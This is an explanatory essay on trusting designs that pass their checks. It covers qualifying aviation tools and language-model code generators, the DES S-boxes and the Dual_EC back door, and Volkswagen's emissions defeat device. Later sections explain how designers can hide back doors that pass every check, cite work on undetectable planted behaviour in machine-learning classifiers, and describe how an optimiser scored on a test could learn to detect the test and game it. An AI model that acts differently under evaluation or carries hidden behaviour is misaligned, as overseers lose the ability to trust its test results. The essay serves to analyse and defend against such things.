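A team writing level A flight software might draw the control law for the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, as a diagram and use a code generator to turn the diagram into C code. That code goes into the aircraft, and a bug in the generator could turn a plus sign into a minus. The generator therefore meets criterion 1, and its level in the table is TQL-1. Qualifying it lets the team skip much of the reviewing of the C code against the diagram and much of the piece-by-piece testing.

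The team still tests the finished program, which a compiler has translated from C into machine code. A compiler can also introduce errors, but teams seldom qualify one because these tests check the machine code it produces.

A test tool for the same software runs the tests and reports which conditions they covered. None of its output goes into the aircraft, and the worst it can do is report that a test passed or a condition was covered when it wasn't. It meets criterion 3, so it needs only TQL-5.

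The difference between TQL-1 and TQL-5 is reasonable because a test tool's mistake matters only when the software already has a fault to miss. If one function in 1,000 has a fault and the tool misses one fault in 100, about one function in 100,000 has a fault that goes undetected. A code generator can introduce faults itself, and if its output isn't checked, those faults end up in the aircraft.

The way a team uses a tool can change the tool's qualification level. For example, a team might leave out a run-time check for division by zero because an analysis program reports that it can never happen in the code. If the report were wrong, the aircraft would lack a safeguard, so the program meets criterion 2 and needs TQL-4.

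Specialists disagree about criterion 2. LDRA says a code generator meets criterion 1 if it is unqualified and criterion 2 once it is qualified, because the team then does less verification. Rapita Systems gives a different example, a tool that tests a model instead of the code a qualified generator produces from it. Rapita's reading fits the wording better, because a generator does not automate verification and can insert errors whether or not it is qualified.

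### What a TQL-1 developer must produce

To reach TQL-1, a developer has to build the tool almost as carefully as level A flight software. The evidence under DO-330 includes:

- plans for developing, verifying and qualifying the tool, for controlling its versions, and for quality assurance
- written standards for the tool's requirements, design and code
- requirements stating which inputs the tool accepts, what it must produce from them, and how it must respond to invalid ones
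- the tool's design, source code and executable program, with traces from each requirement to the code that implements it
- reviews and tests against every requirement, with the same coverage of the tool's own code as in the thrust reverser example, and with people other than the authors doing much of the checking
- records of versions and known problems, and a summary of what the developer did

The team using the tool adds its own operational requirements and shows that the tool meets them on the team's own computers.

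SCADE Suite KCG, from the software company Ansys, is the best-known code generator qualified this way. It turns diagrams in a formally defined language into C code, and aircraft makers have used it for level A software, including flight controls. Its developers could write precise requirements because each kind of block in the diagram has an exact meaning. For an addition block with inputs *x* and *y*, the generated code must compute *x* + *y*. An examiner who checks how the tool handles addition blocks learns something about every addition block in every future diagram.

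A TQL-5 test tool requires much less evidence. LDRA describes a support pack based on four documents: operational requirements, a qualification plan, a verification plan with sample code and expected results, and a summary. The user runs the samples and compares the results with the expected ones. Nobody has to trace each requirement through the tool's source code.

Civil aviation authorities require tools to be qualified separately for each project. LDRA notes that neither a good record in earlier use nor a certificate from a testing body such as TÜV can replace this qualification, although some other industries accept them.

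### Why a learned generator does not fit

If a team wanted a language model to write level A code from English requirements, and did not want to check each result, the model would meet criterion 1 and need TQL-1. Its developer would face four obstacles. *Freezing* the model, which means keeping one trained copy and never training it again, would remove only some of them.

Qualification covers one version of a tool in one environment, but companies that offer AI models over the internet often update or withdraw them. A team can avoid this problem by keeping its own frozen copy of a model, although it may have to keep suitable hardware for as long as it maintains the aircraft's software. The team also cannot switch to a better model without repeating the qualification.

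DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. A language model usually picks each next word at random from several likely ones. Its operator can instead set it to always pick the most likely word, or can make the random choices repeatable by fixing the starting point of the random number generator.

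Small differences can remain because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can occasionally change which word is most likely. Engineers can fix the order too, though this slows the computation somewhat. Perotto and colleagues are doing similar work on AIDGE, a French open-source platform for building neural networks that run on aircraft. They want every random seed to be explicit, so that repeating an operation always gives exactly the same result.

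But repeatability is less useful in a language model than in a conventional code generator. Adding a block to a SCADE diagram changes the code in a way the tool's developers can predict, whereas rewording one requirement may lead a language model to restructure the whole program. A test on one input is therefore poor evidence of how the model will handle a similar one.

Freezing the model doesn't make it easier to write requirements for a tool that turns English into code. English has no list of constructs with exact meanings, so nobody can write down the correct output for every input. The developer could write one broad requirement, that the code must do what the English asks, but testing the tool against it would mean fully verifying each piece of code the tool wrote. Accepting only formal diagrams as input would make the problem easier, but conventional generators already handle those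 well.

The developer can trace requirements to the ordinary software that runs the model, but that software would be much the same for a model that wrote terrible code. What the model does depends on its trained numbers, or weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people cannot interpret weights, which limits any direct trace from requirements to implementation. Freezing the weights does not make them easier to interpret.

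Code coverage does not help either, because it measures which code has run, not which data that code has used. A line that reads a table counts as covered once it has read any entry, even if thousands of others are wrong. A neural network is mostly a table of numbers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test can give 100 per cent coverage of one because every input exercises every node.

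Engineers can still trace only the code that a language model writes. Unlike the model's weights, that code is readable, so an engineer can check whether each part serves a requirement.

A good enough record of correct outputs might make up for the missing requirements and traces. Tan's framework for AI-assisted engineering includes a statistical option, and Tan gives the numbers for a simple case. If a fixed model's first 299 accepted outputs are all correct, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of accepted outputs are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent are wrong takes 2,995 outputs, all correct. The figures apply only to that version of the model, and only if future tasks resemble the sample. In a level A program with thousands of functions, even a 0.1 per cent error rate could mean several faulty functions.

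A learned tool that only looks for errors has a better chance of qualifying, because TQL-5 does not require anyone to trace its inner workings. Its developer would still need operational requirements precise enough to test, such as "finds every use of an unset variable" rather than "notices anything suspicious."

### Rules for machine learning that flies

Regulators have worked mostly on the different question of how to approve a trained network that runs on the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance, while the FAA started with individual applications.

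EASA's guidance, published as a series of concept papers, divides AI into systems that assist a person (AI level 1), systems that work alongside one (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). These levels are separate from software levels and TQLs. Engineers of conventional software show that they have turned requirements into code correctly, but for a network EASA asks for *learning assurance*, which is evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on data not used to train it.

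Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, focused on networks trained on labelled examples before installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency's AI programme manager as saying that EASA will at first accept only applications whose AI parts include no level A or B items. That would probably exclude a neural-network version of ACAS X, because collision-avoidance software is normally level B.

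In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal for them in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. As of September, EASA had not responded to the comments. It plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists generative AI, which can write code and text, among the subjects EASA has left for later.

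The FAA's 2024 roadmap starts from existing safety requirements and departs from them only where they clearly fall short. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and the first approvals will cover only learned AI. The FAA also wants people to treat AI as a tool, not a human, so that responsibility stays with the people who build and use it.

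In an early test case, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is only level D. Collins documented the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a way of showing compliance for that function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the rules were not relaxed for the network even though it was a small part of a larger system.

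The two regulators are also taking part in work on a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2024 Perotto and colleagues expected it in 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

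Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a network, and would like more attention to the finished network. The FAA wants to know, among other things, how large the network's errors are likely to be and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

EASA's guidance raises a similar question, because the software that trains a network is a design tool that produces numbers used in flight. A company that wants credit for the reliability of its training software has to qualify that software. EASA prefers companies to rely on it as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen network it produces. The company must also show that the network behaves the same way after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

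### Rules for machine learning that writes what flies

None of these documents gives a method for qualifying a language model that writes flight code. The code is ordinary software, so DO-178C applies to it in full, and DO-330 applies to the model if a team relies on its output without checking it.

EASA (2026) stated the same principle for AI tools in a September discussion paper for aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. Tools whose outputs people "fully and independently" verify may not need qualification. If an organization relies on an unverified output for a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is not a regulation, but it applies the logic already used for compilers.

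The practical course is therefore to leave the model unqualified and check everything it produces. The model would save engineers the work of writing level A code, but they would still review each part against its requirement, run the tests, measure coverage, and trace the source code to the machine code, as they would for a colleague's work.

Teams will also want to automate the checking. The checker then needs qualification, usually only to TQL-5, because it can miss an error but cannot insert one. This is much easier than qualifying a language model to TQL-1, if the checker is a conventional program. For code written from a formal diagram, the checker could be an equivalence checker like those used for arithmetic circuits.

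The checks need to cover more than what is easy to automate. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes using static analysis, which examines code without executing it, to check C++ code from several language models for violations of MISRA C++. These rules forbid error-prone constructions. DO-178C requires coding standards, so this check is necessary, but a function that moves the elevators in the wrong direction can comply with every MISRA rule.

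Using a second AI system as the checker is weaker still, and that system could itself need qualification. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, even when different companies built the models, so agreement between two models is not the independent verification EASA asks for.

### Tan's wing spar

Tan's October 2026 study shows how to check the output outside software. Its workflow assigns an arrangement to each unit of work, rather than rating an AI model's trustworthiness in general. There are five arrangements: a deterministic check decides whether to accept the AI's work, a statistically calibrated check decides, an authorized person decides, engineers keep an established conventional tool, or AI takes no part.

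In the wing-spar analysis, only one of the 17 units relied on a deterministic check of AI output. Six used conventional tools. A person made the decision in the other ten, with AI drafts for four and AI advice for six. Tan did not use the statistical option, because a one-off part has no population of similar cases to sample.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the geometry program without access to the checking program, an engineer's reference version or any later result. The checking program ran the AI's program within a time limit, required a single geometry file in metres, and reopened that file to measure it. Its 23 checks covered the faces, outlines, holes, stiffeners, areas and overall size, each within a stated tolerance. Tan had earlier tested the checking program on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged copies of the reference, and it gave the expected answer every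 time.

If the AI's program had failed three times, an engineer's program would have replaced it and had to pass the same checks. Tan did not need this fallback, but had to judge separately whether the geometry suited the analysis, which the 23 checks did not cover.

The stress calculation used three meshes, with about 3,200, 12,200 and 47,000 elements. Tan had decided in advance that a stress counted as reliable only if it changed by no more than 5 per cent between the two finer meshes. The results at the highest upward load were:

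| Part of the spar | Medium mesh (megapascals) | Fine mesh (megapascals) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flange (top and bottom strips) | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% |
| Stiffener | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% |
| Web (the upright plate) | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% |

The calculated stress in the flange was 246.5 megapascals, well below the 469 at which its aluminium yields, but it was still rising as the mesh was refined, and its final value was unknown. In idealized models, the calculated stress at a sharp corner or a rigid clamp can keep rising as the mesh gets finer. Tan did not establish whether that was happening here. Because the stress figures had not settled, none of the four stress criteria passed.

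Tan had expected trouble where the spar joins the fuselage, so the rule excluded a zone near that end. The highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where the model applies the load, and the rule made no allowance for this. Away from both ends, the flange stress changed by only about 0.2 per cent, but Tan calculated this afterwards and did not change the verdict. Tan could easily have widened the excluded zone until the flange passed, but the rule was fixed in advance, so the gap in it was recorded as a finding.

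The spar's calculated buckling load was 4.8 times the applied load, above the required 1.5 times. The calculation assumes a perfect shape, and Koiter's work on imperfect structures showed that this assumption can overestimate strength.

Tan alone approved the criteria, tested the checking program and made the final judgements, and an aviation authority would want some of that work done independently. The checking program was tested and reviewed, but not proved sound. With only one accepted program, the study cannot show how often the model would succeed on other parts. Tan also had no manual version to compare with, so the study cannot show whether generating and checking the geometry took less work than having an engineer draw it.

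## Cryptographic constants and the choices that acceptance criteria leave open

Tan fixed the wing spar's acceptance rule in advance and had no reason to want a bad spar to pass. Users of encryption cannot assume the same of its designers. Most encryption methods contain *constants*, fixed numbers that are published in the standard and shared by every user. An agency that wants to read other people's messages could propose constants that pass every public check but still let it decrypt those messages. Some constants published without a full rationale have turned out better than people feared, and others worse.

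### The DES S-boxes

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, after a bank asked it to protect cash machine messages, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a secret 56-bit key, mixing the two halves of each block over 16 rounds. Its only nonlinear part is a set of eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that without the S-boxes the cipher would be linear and trivial to break.

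Each S-box has 64 entries of four bits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible tables. The government published the eight tables it used but not its reasons for choosing them. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking codes, had advised IBM. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography*, recalls that the constants seemed to have no reason behind them and that some people feared an NSA trapdoor. The US Senate investigated allegations of improper NSA involvement (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Unclassified Summary*, 1978).

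Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, published its eight criteria for the S-boxes in 1994. Several of them protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM knew about by 1974 but that did not appear in the open literature until around 1990.

The attacker obtains encryptions of two messages, *m* and *m*′, that differ in chosen bits. DES combines message bits with key bits *k* by XOR before they enter an S-box, and the key is the same for both messages, so it cancels:

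(m XOR k) XOR (m′ XOR k) = m XOR m′

Even without knowing the key, the attacker therefore knows how the two S-box inputs differ. If a given input difference often produces the same output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will travel through the rounds. Message pairs that follow the prediction reveal parts of the key.

For each input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. IBM allowed no more than eight of those pairs to share an output difference, so every S-box the difference reaches cuts the attacker's chance to a quarter or less. Other criteria forced differences to spread to more S-boxes. The best pattern left to an attacker passes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, with a probability of

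7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192

or about 1 in 234. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack publicly, needed the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, six of which involve S-boxes. About one pair in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, follows it that far. This matches their estimate of how many chosen messages the attacker would have to get encrypted on the victim's own machine, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

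Coppersmith says IBM kept the criteria secret, after discussions with the NSA, because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. He helped design the S-boxes and admits to strong opinions about DES, but outsiders' results support him. According to the Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the S-boxes resisted differential cryptanalysis much better than randomly chosen ones would have. The short key was a weakness that outsiders could see, and the article says the NSA tried to get it cut from 64 bits to 48 before settling for 56.

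IBM's criteria required that no single output bit be close to a linear function of the input bits, but they did not cover combinations of output bits. If one output bit is a complicated function *t* and another is *t* XOR *a*, where *a* is an input bit, each may look complicated by itself, but XORing them always gives *a*. Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, developed an attack that uses such near-linear relations. It needs less text than the differential attack but is still impractical. Coppersmith writes that a broader criterion would have made DES more resistant to it, and that he does not recall the team having one.

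Many S-boxes met the criteria for DES. James Hughes (2004), in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, recalls Walt Tuchman of IBM telling him that a computer printed out candidates that met the requirements, and that the chip developers picked the set that would give the smallest circuit. This account is second-hand, but the reason it gives is an ordinary engineering one.

### The two points in Dual_EC

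Encryption keys come from random numbers. Computers gather only a little physical randomness, so they use a *pseudorandom number generator* to stretch it into a long stream. They send some of the stream over the network unencrypted and use some for secret keys, so nobody should be able to predict later numbers from earlier ones.

Dual_EC is a generator based on an *elliptic curve*, a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. A rule for adding two points gives a third, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number, as in 3*P* = *P* + *P* + *P*. Computing *sP* is quick even when *s* has 77 digits, but finding *s* from *P* and *sP* is believed to be infeasible.

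The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. If the generator's secret internal state is *s*, then

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

where x( ) means the *x*-coordinate of a point. An ordinary observer cannot get from the output to *s*. But suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the attack. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. The right one gives the *x*-coordinate of a point R = sQ, and the curve's equation gives the *y*-coordinate. Then

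dR = dsQ = sP

and the *x*-coordinate of that point is the next state. From there the attacker can calculate every later output, unless the user mixes in fresh input that the attacker cannot guess.

A toy version with ordinary numbers modulo 101 shows the algebra. Let *Q* = 7 and *d* = 5, so *P* = 35. If *s* = 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84 and the next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which is 16 modulo 101. An observer who sees 84 and knows *d* can calculate 5 × 84 = 420 and get the same next state, 16. In this version, anyone could find *d* by division. On the elliptic curve, nobody knows a practical way to find *d*, but whoever created the points could have chosen *d* first and multiplied *Q* by it.

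Some such *d* exists for any two points on this curve. There is a back door only if somebody knows *d*, and examining *P* and *Q* cannot show whether anyone does.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, who was working on the standard at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where *Q* had come from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, which meant that somebody had picked a secret multiplier. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating *Q* that would have made it much harder for anyone to know *d*, and had told him not to discuss it publicly.

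In 2006 other researchers showed that Dual_EC's output was measurably biased, which is a basic fault in a random-number generator. NIST standardized it that June anyway. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and NIST would not validate products that used them. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described what someone who knew the secret number *d* could do. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would. That was a weak reason, because no test of the algorithm could have produced such evidence.

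Evidence came instead from NSA files leaked by Edward Snowden. In September 2013 the New York Times wrote that they appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual_EC, and it was the default in one from RSA Security. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA 10 million dollars to make it the default. After the September reports, NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm. In April 2014 it removed Dual_EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). A bulletin by Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) describes the final revision, which omits the algorithm.

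The value of *d* for the standard points has never become public. To test whether the attack would work in practice, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers replaced the points in several libraries with new ones whose *d* they knew. On a small cluster, recovering the state from an encrypted web connection took about two seconds for one version of RSA's library and up to 64 minutes for another. Their website, Project Bullrun, leaves open whether Dual_EC was created with a back door. The case for a deliberate back door is strong, but it rests on memos, emails and a payment.

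Assurances from insiders would not have settled the question either. Richard George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, told GCN (2011) that DES "had to be as good as advertised". In 2014 he also defended Dual_EC, saying the NSA had simply wanted a generator it could use itself.

### Counting the acceptable designs

A saboteur could build a weakness into Dual_EC directly, but Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, consider one who has to search for a weak curve. They suppose that the person choosing a standard elliptic curve secretly knows of a flaw that affects a small fraction of the curves everyone else thinks are sound, and ask how many curves that person could try without arousing suspicion.

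If *N* designs pass every criterion and a fraction *p* of them has some further property, a designer can expect about *Np* designs with that property. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the chance that there is at least one:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each acceptable design independently has a one-in-a-million chance of having some property, a designer with 3 million acceptable designs can expect three to have it, and the chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. A designer who picked one without checking for the property would get it one time in a million.

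The surprise in the 2015 paper is how large *N* can be. Brainpool, a German consortium, had objected to earlier standards with unexplained constants and derived its own curves from the digits of *e*. Cryptographers call such values "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". Brainpool put the digits through a *hash function*, which scrambles its input into a random-looking number, and counted upwards until a curve passed its security criteria. Bernstein and colleagues listed alternatives for each step that the public would probably find just as natural:

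| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting constant, such as π, *e*, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 |
| How to get the second curve constant's input from the first's | 8 |
| Where in the starting constant to begin | about 2 |
| Rounding or cutting off the last digit | about 1.5 |

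The last figure is 1.5 because the two methods agree half the time. The options multiply to roughly 900,000 procedures, and the researchers tried about 2²⁰, a little over a million. As a harmless stand-in for a secret flaw, they looked for the string BADA55 in the first constant of the resulting curve, written in hexadecimal (base 16). About one constant in 136,000 contains this string, so about eight of the procedures should have produced it. The researchers found several and published two, including a tidy-looking one based on cos(1).

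Other ways of justifying a curve leave more or less freedom. The chances below are for a one-in-a-million flaw:

| How the designer justifies the curve | Acceptable choices | Chance that at least one has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| It is the fastest | under 960 | under 0.1% |
| It has the smallest constants that meet the criteria | 294,912 | 26% |
| Its constants come from a nothing-up-my-sleeve number | about 2²⁰ | 65% |
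| The same, with freedom over the prime and the curve's form | over 2³⁰ | almost 100% |

These counts depend on what the public would accept, which Bernstein and colleagues inferred from past standards rather than from a survey. They do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a curve this way. Doing so would require a flaw that is not publicly known, because curves with publicly known flaws fail the public criteria.

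In engineering, *N* can be far larger. The Ariane processor's macros can be arranged in roughly 10²²⁶ ways, and if only one in 10²⁰⁰ passed every check, about 10²⁶ would be left. The practical limit is then the difficulty of finding the rare design, unless the designer can construct it directly, as whoever chose Dual_EC's points could.

### Benefit, accident or sabotage

The freedom to choose among designs that meet the criteria is neutral. IBM's chip developers used it to get a smaller circuit, while the null at the zenith of NASA's first evolved antenna was an accident. With Dual_EC, somebody very probably used it for sabotage. Testing against the stated criteria cannot distinguish these cases, because all *N* designs pass.

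More testing may not help even when the tester can try any input. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a machine learning classifier can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient tester could find by querying the classifier. Later work by Goldwasser and others shows that, in some simple settings, such behaviour can be removed without first being detected.

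### Reducing the designer's freedom

Publishing how the constants were generated limits a designer's freedom to choose them but doesn't remove it. NIST's older curves came with *seeds*, arbitrary numbers that a hash function turns into a curve constant. It is hard to work backwards from a chosen constant to a seed, but a designer can try seeds until one gives a curve with the desired property, then publish only that seed. Bernstein and colleagues did this for a marker that appears in about one of every 4.3 billion curves. Only about one curve in 33,000 also met their security criteria, but a cluster of 41 graphics cards found a curve with both within seven hours.

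A published procedure also helps only if people run it. Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's original procedure, and it did not reproduce any of the standard's curves below 512 bits. The standard was about ten years old by then, and they found no earlier mention of the problem. A later Brainpool document contained a working procedure.

For Dual_EC, though, a published procedure would have been a very effective remedy. If NIST had derived *Q* by hashing a public phrase, a saboteur would have gained nothing by trying a million phrases, because finding *d* for even one of them is infeasible.

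Another approach is to leave the designer nothing to choose. Requiring the fastest curve comes closest, leaving fewer than 960 possibilities, but Bernstein and colleagues know of no proposal that leaves only one. Bernstein designed Curve25519, the best-known example of this approach, but readers can check the count themselves. Even a rule that allowed only one curve could, by bad luck, select one with an unknown flaw. Most engineering problems, including topology optimization, also have no single best answer.

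Somebody else could instead redesign the product from the same criteria. The new version would contain the first designer's secret property only by chance, and comparing the two might show that the original was unusual. Outsiders could do this for the S-boxes after Coppersmith's disclosure, and De Meyer and Vaudenay took up the problem of generating them in *DES S-box Generator*. But in the 1970s, an outsider who didn't know about differential cryptanalysis would probably have produced a weaker cipher, without the original's hidden protection against it. Redesign is also expensive, and both teams may overlook the same thing.

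Tighter criteria reduce *N*, which helps even if they have nothing to do with the hidden property. If a new criterion rules out all but one in 1,000 of the 3 million designs, the expected number with the one-in-a-million property falls from three to 0.003. A criterion that tests for the property directly would be better still, but someone has to think of it. The designer must not choose the criteria, because much of the freedom behind the figure of 294,912 came from deciding which security and convenience requirements to impose.

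Finally, somebody other than the designer could choose at random among the passing designs. The chance of picking a design with a one-in-a-million property is then one in a million again, however many designs there are. To make the draw, several people could each commit to a secret number, reveal the numbers together, and use the sum to pick a design. The draw can be trusted if at least one participant is honest and nobody can back out after seeing the others' numbers.

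Random selection works only if the pool is fair. If the designer supplies 100 candidates that all have the same flaw, any draw will pick a flawed design, so the pool has to come from a complete list or from several independent designers. Random selection also prevents designers from choosing for useful properties, as IBM did when it chose the smallest circuit. It does little about common flaws, since a flaw that affects 5 per cent of passing designs will still turn up in one draw out of 20 on average.

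## Volkswagen's emissions software and AI systems that game their tests

Unlike Dual_EC, the random-number generator with the suspect constants, Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in test laboratories than when customers drove them. Their software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during them. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but their results did not show how much the same cars emitted on the road.

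### How the software recognized the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. To certify a car in the United States, a laboratory runs it on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, public schedule of speeds, called the FTP-75, and instruments measure the exhaust. The first two phases last about 1,370 seconds, after which the driver normally switches the engine off for a while.

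The Volkswagens had one of two systems for removing NOx. A *lean NOx trap* stores the gas on a catalyst, and the engine has to burn extra fuel at intervals to clear it. *Selective catalytic reduction* (SCR) injects a urea solution that helps turn NOx into nitrogen and water. A carmaker can save fuel or urea by running these systems less.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first notice of violation to Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. It covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The notice describes a software switch that used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, the car follows the test's published speeds while the steering wheel stays almost still, which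 rarely happens on a road.

When the inputs matched a test, the software used engine settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration" (a dynamometer is the set of rollers). At other times it used a "road calibration", which made the trap or the SCR system less effective. EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* puts NOx in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that nearly half a million cars had the software.

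A second notice, in November 2015, concerned 3.0-litre engines in Volkswagens, Audis and Porsches. According to DieselNet, a website about diesel technology, the software in these cars changed the injection timing, the fuel pressure and the amount of exhaust fed back into the engine during a test. This reduced the NOx leaving the engine and made the exhaust hotter, so the SCR catalyst warmed up sooner and worked better. A timer ended this mode one second after the 1,370-second mark, when a car on the rollers would normally have stopped. The EPA first alleged this about some 2014 to 2016 models, but Volkswagen and Audi then told it that the software was in all their 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

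### What the road measurements showed

The first evidence came from engineers who were not looking for a switch. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned from West Virginia University. (Gregory Thompson, who led the tests, is not the Adrian Thompson of the evolved circuit.) The group put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove each over five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and mountain roads. The limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

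| Car | NOx system | On the rollers (grams per kilometre) | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lean NOx trap | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | SCR | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | SCR | not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

The California Air Resources Board ran the roller tests in its own laboratory. West Virginia University later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

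The group had ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars had a stored fault code, and all had covered less than 15,000 miles, too little for the catalysts to have worn out. The road tests also began with a warm engine. Emissions are usually highest after a cold start, so starting warm should have made the road figures lower than the laboratory ones.

Some results suggested other explanations. Car A emitted between 19 and 90 per cent more NOx while burning soot out of its particle filter, but even a 90 per cent increase is far too small to explain a factor of 15. Car B averaged six times the limit on a highway journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres, yet it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour, so an engineer could reasonably have blamed hills. The report contained no accusations, and its conclusions covered only those three cars.

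Establishing the cause took another 16 months. According to the EPA's September notice, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014. California's regulators then retested some of them and found that the recall had done little. Volkswagen admitted to using the software only after the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The road measurements had revealed a discrepancy, but the regulators learned its cause only because they could withhold approval.

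On 25 September 2015 the EPA began testing all 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel models on sale, using updated procedures it had designed to find such software. These tests led directly to the second notice, according to EHS Today's *Porsche, Audi Added to List of Volkswagen Cars With Defeat Devices*.

### Designs that can tell they are on test

The evolved antenna on ST5 is a piece of bent wire. It can perform differently in a test chamber than in orbit, for example because the chamber lacks the rest of the spacecraft, but engineers who understand the surroundings can correct for the difference. Unlike the antenna, a design with sensors and a processor can detect where it is and switch its behaviour, so the same test results justify less confidence in it.

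Repeating the test does not help. Car B's laboratory result was the average of three runs that agreed closely, and a thousand runs would probably have agreed just as closely, because the software would have behaved the same way in each.

Suppose that out of 1,000 designs, 900 are sound, 90 have an ordinary defect, and 10 are defective but detect the test and pass it. The test passes 99 per cent of the sound designs and 10 per cent of those with an ordinary defect, leaving 891 sound designs, 9 with an ordinary defect and all 10 that detect the test. After a second, independent test, on average fewer than one design with an ordinary defect remains, but all 10 that detect the test are still there, and no number of further tests of the same kind would remove them.

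Some designs that compute are easier to check. Anyone with the ACAS X table can read the advice it gives in every state, and an equivalence check on an adder covers every input. Either method would expose a hidden second behaviour if it covered everything the design can sense. A proof of the Volkswagen software that covered speed and engine time but assumed a fixed steering angle would have missed the switch. Aviation's rule that developers must trace code to requirements would also have helped, because developers would have had to name the requirement that called for two calibrations.

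A difference between test and use need not be deliberate, as Layzell found with the circuits that needed an oscilloscope attached. A search program could even produce Volkswagen's design without anyone intending fraud. Suppose it scores engine controllers on fuel use over all driving, with a heavy penalty if NOx exceeds the limit on the test cycle. To use invented figures, a controller that always runs clean uses 5.3 litres per 100 kilometres, while one that always runs dirty uses 5.0 litres but gets the penalty. One that runs clean only during the test cycle uses about 5.0 litres and gets no penalty, so it scores best. The same scoring would favour this design in any search that can use the relevant sensors.

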